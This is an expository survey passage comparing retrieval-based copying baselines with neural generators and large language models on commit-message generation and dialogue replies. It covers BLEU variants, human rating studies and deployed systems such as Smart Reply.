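Liu and colleagues also looked at the 30 commits on which the network outscored NNGen. In 20 of them, both messages were poor, and the network scored higher only because it got the first verb right. In nine others, the network's message matched a training message except for capitalisation, so the network had in effect retrieved a better neighbour. In the remaining case, the network's message was new. The developer had written "prepare release HikariCP - 1.3.8", and the network produced the same words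 with the version number 1.3.9, while NNGen returned "prepare for next development iteration".

Neither system could exactly reproduce about 6 percent of the test messages, because they contained a word that appeared neither in the training set nor in the diff, usually the name of another part of the program. Liu and colleagues calculated that a system that matched the network on those commits and was perfect on all the others would score 92.94, so the missing words explain little of the poor results.

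### Neighbours from the same project

NNGen searched commits from many projects, but Etemadi and Monperrus (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours*, found that it gained almost nothing from including other projects. They traced the commits in the cleaned data back to their projects. For 60 percent of the test commits, the nearest neighbour came from the same project, and the copied messages had an average BLEU of 13.13. When the neighbour came from another project, the average was 3.29.

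The second group might simply have been harder, so they also ran three versions of the search on the same 1,665 test commits, all from projects with more than 50 training commits. NNGen scored 17.06 when it searched the whole store, 17.64 when it searched only the test commit's own project, and 2.68 when it searched only other projects. The median project had about 100 training commits, so searching roughly 100 examples worked slightly better than searching many thousands.

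This fits the distance argument, because commit messages are full of names that mean something in only one project. Two diffs from the same project probably share those names and the team's phrasing, while the message for a similar-looking diff from elsewhere rarely has the right words. Copying therefore can't help much in a project with no history. Etemadi and Monperrus note that the approach might also fail in projects without settled conventions for their messages.

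### Other scores, other data, and the order of time

Tao and colleagues found that studies of commit messages used at least three versions of BLEU. The version behind the 31.92 is case-sensitive and unsmoothed, so "fix merge conflicts" scores 0 against "Fix merge conflicts". A case-insensitive, smoothed version gives it 100. The researchers had three experts rate 100 messages whose scores differed widely between versions. The smoothed version had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.20 for the unsmoothed one. The lack of smoothing does less harm when a study pools its counts over thousands of messages, as Jiang and Liu and their colleagues did.

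The choice of BLEU version can still change which system ranks first. On Jiang's data, original or cleaned, NNGen came first under all three versions. On a larger collection of 90,661 Java commits without duplicates, it came first under the unsmoothed version but last of five systems under the smoothed one, scoring 9.07 against 15.45 for the best network. Tao and colleagues attribute NNGen's strength on the older data partly to repetition, since 16 percent of the messages in the cleaned test set also occur in the training set.

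They then collected 450,000 commits in each of five programming languages and split them in three ways: at random, by date (with training commits before test commits) and by project (with no project in both sets). The table gives the average smoothed BLEU over the five languages.

| System | Random split | Split by date | Split by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 17.82 | 9.86 | 5.97 |
| Network that can copy words from the diff | 16.74 | 12.98 | 8.61 |
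| Network that uses the structure of the code | 13.01 | 11.17 | 7.76 |
| Jiang's network | 14.12 | 6.82 | 5.83 |

NNGen led on the random split but lost to two networks on the others, including the split by date. The split by date is a fairer test of a practical tool, because a random split puts later commits in the store, including follow-ups to the change being described, and a programmer writing a message today doesn't have those. NNGen still beat Jiang's network, so the 2018 result holds for that system, but not for neural networks in general.

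The better networks were also doing something fairly simple. Dong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation*, examined the messages of five networks on the collection of 90,661 commits. Between 86 and 90 percent fitted one of four simple patterns, such as "Add ..." or "Fix ... in ...", compared with 47 percent of the developers' messages. The researchers then retrained the networks on diffs in which they had replaced every word with a mark showing only whether its line was added, deleted or unchanged. The best network's BLEU fell only from 17.48 to 15.42, still higher than two of the other networks scored with the full code.

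The networks had mostly learnt to write "Add" for added lines and "Fix" for mixed changes. Such short, typical phrases can raise an overlap score, so some of the networks' lead over NNGen on data without duplicates may come from generic wording.

### Giving the neighbour to a generator

*Context-Aware Retrieval-based Deep Commit Message Generation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) includes a commit that shows how copying and generating fail in different ways. The developer's message was "Add missing SideOnly in BaseMod", where SideOnly is a rare label in Java code. A retrieval method returned "fix unneeded SideOnly in QuadTree", which has the rare word but reverses the meaning and names the wrong file. A neural network generated "fix up missing in server", which omits the rare word.

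Their system, CoRec, runs one trained network on both the new diff and its nearest neighbour. At each word, it adjusts the probabilities computed from the new diff using those computed from the neighbour, so a rare word in a similar commit becomes more likely to appear. The researchers reported an average BLEU gain of 19 percent over NNGen. But when Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RACE*, tested both systems on Tao's five languages, CoRec beat NNGen on C++ and JavaScript and lost on Java, C# and Python.

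Shi and colleagues fault CoRec for using the neighbour only after training. Their own system, RACE, uses it during training as well. RACE finds the closest old diff, feeds that commit's message to the network along with the new diff, and weights the message by the similarity of the two diffs. For a commit that filtered out unavailable databases, RACE retrieved the message 'Revert "Filter out unavailable databases"' and dropped the "Revert", which a copying program can't do.

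RACE scored 25.66 on Java, 26.33 on C# and 21.79 on Python, against 19.41, 22.15 and 16.06 for NNGen. Part of that lead comes from CodeT5, the network pretrained on code that RACE starts from. Without retrieval, CodeT5 scored 22.21 on C#, about the same as NNGen, and 17.99 on Python, so the retrieved neighbour contributed most of the gain on those two languages.

Four experienced developers also rated messages for 50 diffs from 0 to 4. For how much important information the messages contained, RACE averaged 2.49, CoRec 1.05 and NNGen 1.03. CommitBERT, another pretrained network, averaged 1.22, and an early translation network 0.74. Although CoRec had a higher BLEU score than NNGen, the developers rated the two almost equally, and they rated RACE clearly above all the others.

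### Beside large language models

Large language models have since overtaken all these systems. In a 2024 comparison by Xue and colleagues, cited in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), these models beat the earlier commit-message systems on both automatic scores and human judgement. Researchers still report NNGen, though, and the most informative recent comparison is in *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *CAMGen* tests NNGen on 7,522 Java, C++ and Python commits from the ApacheCM collection, after removing the test commits from the retrieval store.

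The table compares NNGen with CCT5, a smaller network pretrained on code changes and then trained on the same collection, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model from December 2025. DeepSeek appears twice, once with only the diff and once inside CAMGen, which adds related code and examples of past commits from the same project. Three people with development experience rated messages for 50 of the commits on a scale of 0 to 4, without knowing where each message came from. "Coverage" is how fully a message describes the main change, and "reason" is how well it explains why the programmer made that change.

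| System | BLEU, Java | BLEU, C++ | BLEU, Python | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGen | 6.11 | 6.57 | 7.96 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| CCT5 | 13.01 | 12.21 | 10.71 | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, diff only | 9.71 | 8.92 | 10.53 | 2.65 | 2.30 |
| CAMGen with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.42 | 12.09 | 14.01 | 3.34 | 3.05 |

NNGen came last on BLEU in all three languages, scoring 63 to 76 percent as high as the language model given only the diff. The gap was far larger in the raters' scores, where the model's coverage was nearly seven times as high. Raters also scored NNGen's messages lower for clarity and fluency, 1.55 against 3.68, although people had written all of them. Developers' messages are often terse, and a message written for one change is hard to understand beside the diff for another.

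BLEU also ranked CCT5 above DeepSeek in every language when DeepSeek was given only the diff, but the raters clearly preferred DeepSeek. Unlike DeepSeek, CCT5 had learnt the collection's wording, which BLEU rewards. Xiong and colleagues cite related evidence from Tsvetkov and colleagues, who used both expert and simulated edits to measure how much editing GPT-4's commit messages needed. BLEU was only weakly correlated with the amount of editing. So on this task, a retrieval baseline's BLEU is now a poor measure of how far it trails a language model.

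Retrieval remains useful as a source of examples. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026), a review of the field, describes a broad comparison in which retrieved examples improved the messages but too many made the results worse. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that similar-looking changes may need different messages when the context differs, which is a reason to give the old message to a model instead of copying it.

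To measure what the examples contribute, Xiong and colleagues gave DeepSeek one kind of context at a time on 1,000 of the commits. Past commits from the same project, retrieved with the method from the group's earlier system, *CoRaCMG* (2025), raised BLEU from 9.92 to 12.30. Code that works with the changed code raised it only to 10.96. The raters, however, scored messages written with that code higher for coverage, at 3.05 against 2.96 with past commits and 2.65 with neither. Past messages mainly supply a project's phrasing, which can raise BLEU, while the related code helps the model work out what the change does.

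## Human ratings of dialogue replies

Copying should work better for conversation than for headlines, X-ray reports or commit messages, because an old reply to a fairly similar message will often do. But overlap scores are least reliable for dialogue, so researchers asked people to judge the replies, and the findings about copying changed more than once between 2011 and 2021.

### Copying and translation on Twitter

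Ritter and colleagues ran their pairwise comparisons in 2011, before neural generators were available, so they compared copying with their phrase-based translation system. Judges had to pick the reply that was on the post's topic and made sense as an answer. The table gives the share of posts on which the majority of three judges preferred the first system, and each system's BLEU score out of 100. A "common reply" is chosen at random from the replies that occurred at least twice in the training data.

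| First system | Second system | Judges preferred the first | BLEU, first | BLEU, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Input matching | 64.5% | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Translation | Output matching | 59.3% | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| Output matching | Input matching | 57.8% | 1.59 | 0.40 |
| Translation | Common reply | 88.0% | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Translation | Real human reply | 14.5% | – | – |

The translation system beat both kinds of copying, and output matching beat input matching. The three results are consistent with each other. Based on the odds in the second and third rows multiplied together, translation should beat input matching about 67 percent of the time, close to the 64.5 percent of comparisons in which judges preferred it.

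Ritter and colleagues expected the judges to punish translation for its grammatical errors, since it was the only system that composed new sentences. They concluded that translation's ability to fit a reply to the details of the post mattered more. Copying also had less of an advantage in fluency than usual, because the stored human tweets were full of errors.

They attribute input matching's poor results to its extra step, which adds another source of error. One test post complained about watching films in the living room. Input matching returned "you need to invest in one of those turbo fans", which was probably a reply to a complaint about something else, such as the heat. Output matching returned a reply that began "someone was watching in the living room", which is not a very good answer but is at least relevant to the post.

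BLEU agreed with the judges in four of the five comparisons where both are available, counting one between two versions of the translation system. The exception is the second row, where the judges preferred translation but BLEU put output matching well ahead. Chance differences between the sampled posts don't easily explain this, since output matching had BLEU scores of 1.53 and 1.59 on its two samples, while translation never scored above 1.23 on its four.

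Human replies beat the translation system's on 85.5 percent of posts, after the researchers had removed human replies that ignored the post. They didn't compare copied replies with human ones, but copied replies had lost to the translation system's, so they would probably have done even worse. A reply copied from a close enough neighbour should beat another person's reply about half the time. The neighbours that ordinary word matching found among 1.3 million conversations were evidently not that close.

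### Weibo, with trained rankers

Better matching could close some of that gap. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, Ji, Lu and Li (2014) built a reply system for Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Their store held 38,016 posts with 618,104 comments, which they collected over two months from a loose community of 3,200 users interested in language processing and machine learning. They dropped comments shorter than five characters, such as "Wow", so the system couldn't return the most generic replies.

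For each of 422 posts, simple search methods retrieved about 30 comments that people had written under other posts. The researchers labelled a comment suitable if they couldn't tell whether it was an original reply to the post. It had to be relevant, logically consistent with the post, and the right kind of response, such as an answer or a follow-up to a question. A comment about London was usually unsuitable under a post about Paris, though "The fall of London is nice too" could be suitable.

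A trained ranker then ordered the candidates. With features based mainly on output matching, its first choice was suitable for 48.9 percent of posts. Adding input matching raised this to 56.7 percent, so each kind of matching found good replies that the other missed. Three further trained models brought the figure to 63.7 percent. One of them learnt which words in a reply tend to go with which words in a post, and another estimated which words conveyed the topic. The topic-word model helped with a post that recommended one code-management tool over another because a "rookie" could learn it quickly, for which the basic ranker had put two comments about rookies at the top.

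The test posts came from the same community and two months as the store, so close matches were more likely than they would be for posts from another community or period. Ji and colleagues also did not compare retrieval with a generator.

*Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (Shang, Lu and Li, 2015) compared three sequence-to-sequence networks with a retrieval system. Each network trained for about two weeks on 4.4 million pairs of Weibo posts and replies. The "global" network compresses the whole post into one vector, the "local" network uses attention, and the hybrid does both. The retrieval system searched the same pairs and ranked the results by 14 features, with weights learnt from 6,017 labelled pairs.

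Five people with at least three years' experience using Weibo rated the replies to 110 new posts. They imagined they had written each post and gave each reply 2 points if it was clearly suitable, 1 if it would suit only a particular situation or was very general, and 0 if it was unsuitable.

| System | Mean score | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid network | 1.156 | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
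| Local network | 1.065 | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Retrieval | 0.984 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Global network | 0.969 | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Phrase-based translation | 0.313 | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

Only the hybrid clearly beat retrieval (p = 0.003). The local network's lead could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the global network scored about the same as retrieval. Even the hybrid's p-value is probably somewhat too low, because the test seems to have treated the five ratings of each reply as independent observations.

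Translation came last by a wide margin, although it had beaten copying on Twitter. Shang and colleagues ran the standard translation software without Ritter and colleagues' changes, and the unmodified software tends to repeat the post. The retrieval system was also stronger than the ones tested on Twitter because it had a trained ranker.

The retrieval program made familiar mistakes. For a post about going out in fine weather, it copied a reply addressed to someone called WenShan. For "High fever attacks me every New Year's Day", it returned "High fever", while the hybrid wrote "Get well soon and stay healthy!" Shang and colleagues observed that the networks avoided such errors by seldom mentioning names or dates. Their instructions to raters partly accounted for this by limiting very general replies to one point out of two.

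### How well scores follow the raters

Rating every reply by hand is slow, so other researchers tried to make overlap scores usable for conversation. In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses* (2015), Sordoni, Galley and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 29 million Twitter exchanges. Unlike the copying and translation systems of the time, the networks took account of the message before the latest one. The full system combined the networks' scores with features from a translation system, and the researchers report consistent gains over both translation and input matching.

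Sordoni and colleagues gave each test message more than one reference reply. For each message, a search program found 15 old exchanges whose message and reply both resembled the test message and its true reply. People rated how well each old reply fitted the new conversation, and the researchers kept those that averaged at least 4 out of 5. This left an average of 3.58 references per message. If that figure includes the original reply, people accepted only about one in six of the retrieved replies, even though the search had used the true reply as a guide, which a working baseline can't do. With these extra references, and with systems tuned to raise BLEU, the researchers found that BLEU ranked the systems much as human judges did.

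Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested the more common case of a single reference. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu technical-support chats, with five replies to each:

- a random reply from elsewhere in the test set
- a reply retrieved by TF-IDF
- a reply retrieved by a dual encoder, a trained network that compares a conversation with candidate replies
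- a reply written by HRED, a neural generator that reads a conversation message by message
- a reply written by a person

Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated every reply from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings hardly agreed with the others'. They didn't ask about fluency, because people had written four of the five replies, so the ratings left out one of the usual advantages of copying.

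The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic score and the average human rating. The correlation is 1 when both rank the replies in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With 100 replies, a value below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

| Automatic score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to two-word runs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word runs | 0.34 | 0.12 |
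| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The raters agreed closely with one another, so the weak correlations are due to problems with the automatic scores. All but four of the replies had a four-word BLEU of practically zero. Replies close in length to the reference also had a higher single-word BLEU than the others (0.17 against 0.10), although human ratings of the two groups were almost the same (2.66 and 2.57). Removing common words and punctuation cut the correlation between two-word BLEU and human ratings on Twitter from 0.36 to 0.20, so part of the apparent agreement came from words that carry little meaning.

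When someone wrote of never having felt so sad, the scores that compare word vectors, which are supposed to capture meaning, mistakenly gave a high mark to the reply "i 'm just so happy for you". This is probably because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", which was in the reference. A retrieval program can make the same error when it searches, since a stored reply with relevant vocabulary may express the wrong sentiment.

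Input matching also scored higher than output matching on averaged word vectors, by 0.53 to 0.48 on Twitter and 0.57 to 0.54 on Ubuntu. Ritter and colleagues' judges had preferred output matching. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the programs and posts differed, but Liu and colleagues' correlations give little reason to trust the vectors over the judges.

These correlations are for single replies. A score that is nearly useless on one reply can still rank systems correctly over thousands if its errors average out. Errors that favour one kind of system, as BLEU's did with output matching, don't average out.

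### Chatting in character

In 2018, researchers began having people hold whole conversations with a system before rating it. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) created a data set for this, PersonaChat, in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Crowd workers wrote 1,155 short character descriptions, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other workers played these characters in pairs and tried to get to know each other. They produced 10,907 conversations with about 162,000 messages, each at most 15 words long.

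Zhang and colleagues compared retrieval systems with recurrent generators and had people rate 100 conversations per model. The simplest retriever matched inputs by TF-IDF and added the words of the character description to the query. Others learnt to match a conversation with stored replies. The most elaborate, a key-value memory network, compared the conversation first with the character description and then with stored conversations, and used the replies to the most similar ones to help rank the candidates. Raters found systems trained on PersonaChat more engaging than those trained on Twitter or film subtitles.

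*Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018) followed the same procedure on an enlarged version of the data. People had 100 conversations of 10 to 20 turns with each system and rated it from 1 to 5 for engagingness, fluency and consistency. They also guessed which of two described characters the system had been playing. The retriever was the key-value memory network, and the generator was a sequence-to-sequence network with attention. A third system, RetrieveNRefine, gave the retrieved reply to the generator as extra input. "Rare words" in the table are words with a frequency below 100.

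| System | Engagingness | Fluency | Consistency | Character identified | Words per reply | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 2.70 | 3.50 | 3.90 | 90% | 11.7 | 0.4% |
| Retriever | 3.66 | 3.83 | 3.61 | 73% | 13.1 | 4.0% |
| RetrieveNRefine, best version | 3.80 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 65% | 12.7 | 2.3% |
| People | – | – | – | – | 13.0 | 3.0% |

The retriever scored almost one point higher than the generator on engagingness, a gap more than five times the standard error of the difference. Weston and colleagues note that this agreed with earlier results. The generator did better on consistency and on staying in character, as one would expect. Every stored reply came from somebody playing a particular character, usually not the one the system was playing, so a copied sentence about "my" job or pets can contradict what the system said earlier. When a man called George greeted it,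 the retriever answered "hello george my name is pink".

Giving the generator a retrieved reply helped very little at first because the network mostly ignored it, and this first version scored 2.94 for engagingness. For the second version, the researchers removed the character description from the generator's input but let the retriever keep it, so the generator had to rely on the retrieved reply. Engagingness rose to 3.50. The network's small edits to retrieved replies made them worse on balance. In a sentence about trying to "peak in on a jazz concert", for example, it changed "peak" to "glacier". The third version therefore returned the retrieved reply unchanged whenever it contained more than 60 percent of the words in the network's draft.

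The generators' engagingness scores rose with the amount of copying. The plain generator scored 2.70, and 3 percent of its replies matched the retrieved reply in over 80 percent of their words. The three versions scored 2.94, 3.50 and 3.80, and 8, 42 and 53 percent of their replies matched that closely. The retriever, which always copied, scored 3.66, and its difference from the best version could be due to chance.

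In a larger pairwise test, judges read the start of a real conversation and chose between two possible next replies. Excluding ties, they preferred the best RetrieveNRefine system to the retriever by 340 to 284 (p = 0.027). They had no preference in another 572 cases, probably because the two systems so often returned the same sentence.

The same test provides much weaker evidence against the generator. RetrieveNRefine beat it by 1.1 points in full conversations but won only 53.7 percent of decided cases in this test. When RetrieveNRefine copied its reply exactly, it won 290 times and lost 249, a difference that could be due to chance. A single dull reply apparently does little harm, but the harm adds up over 10 or 20 turns. The judges in the pairwise test also read lively conversations between two people, in which a machine wrote only the last line.

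*ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) therefore has judges read two complete conversations side by side and choose the better partner. The study compared seven systems and real people on PersonaChat, and a retrieval model beat every generator. The paper calls this surprising, since most researchers had been working on generators. Retrieval also won on a second task, where the systems could look up background knowledge.

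The winning retrievers of these years were trained neural networks, so the results are weak evidence of how well quick TF-IDF or BM25 baselines perform.

### Why generators were dull

Researchers usually attributed retrieval's lead to the blandness of generated replies, which Weston and colleagues call the "I don't know" problem. Generators of that period normally searched for the most probable sentence, which is often a reply that would fit almost any message.

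Suppose that when asked about their weekend, 3 percent of people say "not much" and the other 97 percent each describe something different. "Not much" is then by far the most probable reply, even for a network that has learnt the human distribution perfectly. A copier, which returns one stored reply, gives a specific answer 97 percent of the time. That answer may describe someone else's weekend, but it is more interesting. Typical outputs tend to do well on overlap scores, as image captions showed, but people who have to keep talking to a system get tired of them.

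The word counts in the table fit this account. The generator used rare words about a seventh as often as people did, and the retriever used them slightly more often than people. Overtraining the generator for 100 passes over the data, to try to make it reproduce training sentences like a retriever, raised its engagingness only from 2.70 to 2.76.

Other differences could also have contributed. Raters found the copied replies more fluent, by 0.33 points, and generators made outright mistakes. When told about a father who worked late on construction sites, this generator replied "i am a big guy so i can help you", which is odd rather than bland. Testing the blandness explanation required making a generator less bland while changing little else.

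### Longer replies reverse the result

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) came close to doing this in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. Their retriever was a 256-million-parameter poly-encoder, a trained network that falls between a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder in speed and accuracy. Their generator had 90 million parameters. They trained both on the same four sets of conversations, which included PersonaChat-style chats and EmpatheticDialogues, and compared them using the method from *ACUTE-EVAL*, in which judges read two conversations and answer the question "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

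In the first round, each system talked to a copy of itself, and judges made about 140 comparisons for each pair of systems. They preferred retrieval to the generator, which used beam search, a method that keeps several partial sentences and extends the most probable ones.

The researchers then changed one setting, requiring the generator to produce at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply. In the second round, crowd workers held 100 conversations of at least 14 turns with each system, and judges compared the conversations.

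| Conversations | Generator's minimum length | Retrieval against generator | Retrieval against retrieve-and-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with itself | None | 67–33 | 60–40 |
| System with a person | 20 tokens | 29–71 | 30–70 |

With a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, the same small generator that had lost two to one won by more than two to one, with no increase in size or training data. Between rounds, Roller and colleagues had also changed the kind of conversation, but length seems to be the main cause. When they removed the minimum and collected new conversations with people, retrieve-and-refine again clearly beat the plain generator. With the minimum, its lead was only 56 to 44 and not significant. Apparently, a generator that must write at least 20 tokens benefits less from having a lively sentence to borrow from.

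Judges also responded strongly to length in other tests. Using a larger generator of 2.7 billion parameters, Roller and colleagues compared several minimum reply lengths with no minimum. A minimum of 5 tokens made no real difference (52 to 48), but judges preferred replies with a minimum of 10 by 68 to 32 and those with a minimum of 20 by 83 to 17. A minimum of 40 did no better than 20. The generator's replies averaged 9.5 tokens without a minimum and 21.3 with a minimum of 20, while people's replies to one another averaged 18.

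The result supports the blandness explanation, since a longer reply usually has to include some detail. But it doesn't separate the gain that came from detail from the gain that came from raters simply preferring longer replies. The retriever had no minimum length, though Roller and colleagues could have limited it to stored replies of at least 20 tokens. Their results don't show how it would have done with that limit.

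The larger generator's replies were still bland. In 100 conversations, it used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. Training it to avoid overused phrases cut this to 60 but did not clearly improve engagingness. Each judge saw only two short conversations, so judges had little chance to notice the repetition. Ratings of this kind do not reflect a lack of diversity in either generated or copied replies.

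In Roller and colleagues' best result, judges preferred the larger generator to real people 49 percent of the time. But the conversations all began with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics, so the researchers didn't think they were anywhere near solving open-ended conversation.

Their tests of the retriever also suggest that copying should work much better for some kinds of conversation than for others. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where one speaker discusses a topic using facts from an encyclopaedia, the retriever picked the true reply out of 100 candidates 91.7 percent of the time. It did so only 62.7 percent of the time on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection by Rashkin and colleagues in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens sympathetically and responds. A larger retriever with 622 million parameters reached 70.2 percent.

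The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that copying is worse at sympathy. "I'm so sorry, that must have been hard" fits thousands of sad stories, so a ranker that picks the wrong one of several such replies is marked wrong even though its answer isn't bad. A reply full of facts about video games suits hardly any other conversation, which makes it easy to identify but much riskier to copy. Roller and colleagues note that human raters found systems more empathetic after training on EmpatheticDialogues.

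### A simple retriever for film recommendations

A year later, copying again beat neural generation. In *Generation-based vs. Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation*, Manzoor and Jannach (2021) compared three systems that recommend films in conversation: two published neural generators, DeepCRS (2018) and KBRD (2019), and a simple retriever they built. All three used ReDial, a collection of more than 10,000 conversations in which one crowd worker recommends films to another.

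The retriever works as follows:

1. Replace film titles with a placeholder, remove common words, and use TF-IDF to find the five stored requests most similar to the user's latest message.
2. Take the replies to those five requests as candidates, keeping to replies of 2 to 12 words.
3. If at least two candidates mention a film, choose the shortest of those. Otherwise choose the reply to the most similar request.
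4. If the chosen reply recommends a film, fill the placeholder with one that a separate program picks from the user's stated tastes, and correct words such as "scary" to match its genre.

The last step means the system isn't strictly a retrieval baseline, but it solves the problem of wrong names by having another program fill in the names. The researchers also tried a neural sentence encoder in place of TF-IDF, which did worse.

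Of the 87 people recruited, 27 failed an attention check and were excluded. The remaining 60 judged 540 situations in total, reading the start of a conversation and rating each of three systems' next replies from 1 (entirely meaningless) to 5 (perfectly meaningful). The retriever averaged 3.71, KBRD 3.46 and DeepCRS 3.13, and all three pairwise differences were significant (p < 0.01).

Participants rated the whole reply, including whether the film was a good suggestion, so some of the retriever's lead may come from its recommendation program. The two generators were also weak. Almost every sentence they produced appeared in the training data in the same or nearly the same form, so in practice all three systems reused old sentences. One generator began to describe a film's plot and stopped at "friends who find their lives in the world of the". Manzoor and Jannach tuned their own system's thresholds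 on a separate sample of conversations but used the published settings for the two generators.

None of the systems could reliably answer questions about a film's cast, genre or plot. In 25 situations that ended with such a question, DeepCRS did best but still got very low ratings more than two thirds of the time. The retriever often changed the subject by recommending a film, and people often rated that reply a 3. Copying can't do much better here, since the conversations in ReDial rarely discuss such details. The study shows that two complicated systems were published without beating a TF-IDF search with a few added rules. This doesn't contradict the results of Roller and colleagues, whose generator was much better trained and only had to make small talk.

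### From 2021 to 2026

Manzoor and Jannach's study is the latest of these comparisons between copied and generated replies, and it predates ChatGPT. More recent studies still use PersonaChat, but with much better generators. In *Score Before You Speak* (2025), people rated replies to 100 conversations on a scale from 1 to 3. The replies came from models fine-tuned in the ordinary way and from models trained with a quality score attached to each example. The new method raised coherence from 2.35 to 2.61, consistency with the character from 2.58 to 2.86, and fluency from 2.90 to 2.98.

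Even the weaker set scored close to the top of the scale for fluency. Copied replies had a clear lead in fluency in 2018 because people had written them, but that lead must now be very small. Scores for character consistency, where copying did badly in 2018, are also close to the top. Copying's remaining advantage is its colourful detail, which may count for less against language models that can be asked for a lively reply.

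None of the ratings above compare a copied human reply with one from a current large language model. The commit-message results suggest that the copied reply would lose badly, but a commit message has to describe one particular change, while small talk allows a much wider range of acceptable replies. Copying from a close neighbour can at best match another person's reply, so the result would depend largely on whether raters now prefer a language model's small talk to a person's. This would be inexpensive to test. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) uses a rating sheet that shows the character, the recent conversation and three candidate replies, which people score from 1 to 5 and then rank. The same sheet could be used to compare replies from a TF-IDF baseline, a trained retriever and a language model, preferably of similar length.

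## Live chat systems that used retrieval

Companies released chat systems that used copied replies while researchers were still comparing such replies in rating studies. Live systems can show things that paid raters can't, such as whether people use a reply in ordinary life and whether the program is fast enough for millions of users. But the evidence is harder to interpret because most of it comes from companies describing their own products, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without the companies' users and data.

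### A public chatbot against a neural network

Cleverbot is a website where people chat with a program that reuses lines people typed in earlier conversations. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) compared it with an early neural generator for open conversation. The generator was a recurrent network trained on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. Both systems answered the same 200 questions. Four judges chose the better answer or declared a tie, and a result counted if at least three agreed.

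The judges preferred the network on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, rated 20 as ties, and disagreed on the other 23. A lead that large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

Vinyals and Le call Cleverbot "rule-based", so they weren't trying to test copying, and their comparison of Cleverbot with a neural network is weak evidence of how well copying works. The two systems drew on different data, and many of the questions required facts or simple reasoning, where a line from an unrelated chat is unlikely to help. When asked how many legs a cat has, Cleverbot answered "An ant." Judging each answer separately also hides contradictions. The network said it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Cleverbot answered the same two questions with "I work in mental health" and "I have no job."

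### Choosing from a fixed list

Smart Reply was a feature of Inbox, Google's former email app, that suggested three short replies a user could send with one tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe the original version, which chose from a fixed list of replies. In effect it was output matching, with a neural network as the similarity measure:

1. A small network estimates whether the message is likely to get a short reply. About 11 percent of messages pass.
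2. An LSTM trained on emails and their replies searches the list for the replies it considers most probable.
3. The program drops replies that mean the same as a higher-scoring one. If all the remaining top replies are positive, it replaces the third with a negative one, such as "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

People used these suggestions for 10 percent of the replies they sent from Inbox on mobile devices. When the researchers turned off the last step, the share of suggestions that people clicked fell by about 7.5 percent.

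Kannan and colleagues also ran a ranking test on messages whose true reply was on the list. The LSTM ranked that reply in its top ten 48.3 percent of the time. A baseline that ranked replies by how common they were, regardless of the message, did so 32.1 percent of the time. Much of the LSTM's success therefore came from how repetitive short emails are.

In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a bi-encoder and a nearest-neighbour search over precomputed reply vectors. The table shows how successive versions performed on live traffic relative to the LSTM system, which is set at 100 percent.

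| Version | Click rate | Time per email |
|---|---|---|
| Slow network scores every reply | not tested live | 500% |
| Vectors make a shortlist, slow network reorders it | 67% | 10% |
| Same, with a bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Same, with better training data and extra email features | 104% | 10% |
| Improved vectors only | 104% | 2% |
| Improved vectors only, with approximate search | 104% | 1% |

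The final version was about 100 times faster than the LSTM. Henderson and colleagues give no margin of error for its 4 percent gain in clicks, so it is safer to treat the two systems as equally good. Both systems chose from a fixed list, so the test compares two ways of searching and does not show how copied text compares with newly written text.

The bonus for common replies corrected a side effect of training. The network learnt to score the true reply above random ones, and common replies turned up more often among the random ones, so it learnt to avoid them. For "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed" and "I have printed it." The researchers therefore added a term to the score:

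final score = S(x, y) + α × log P(y)

Here S(x, y) is the network's score for reply y to email x, P(y) is the probability a language model assigns to the reply without the email as input, and α sets the size of the bonus for probable replies. With the bonus, the suggestions changed to "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't", and users clicked more often. Raters in the chat studies had marked generic replies down, but an email user sends the reply in their own name, so it has to be true, and a vaguer reply is more likely to be true.

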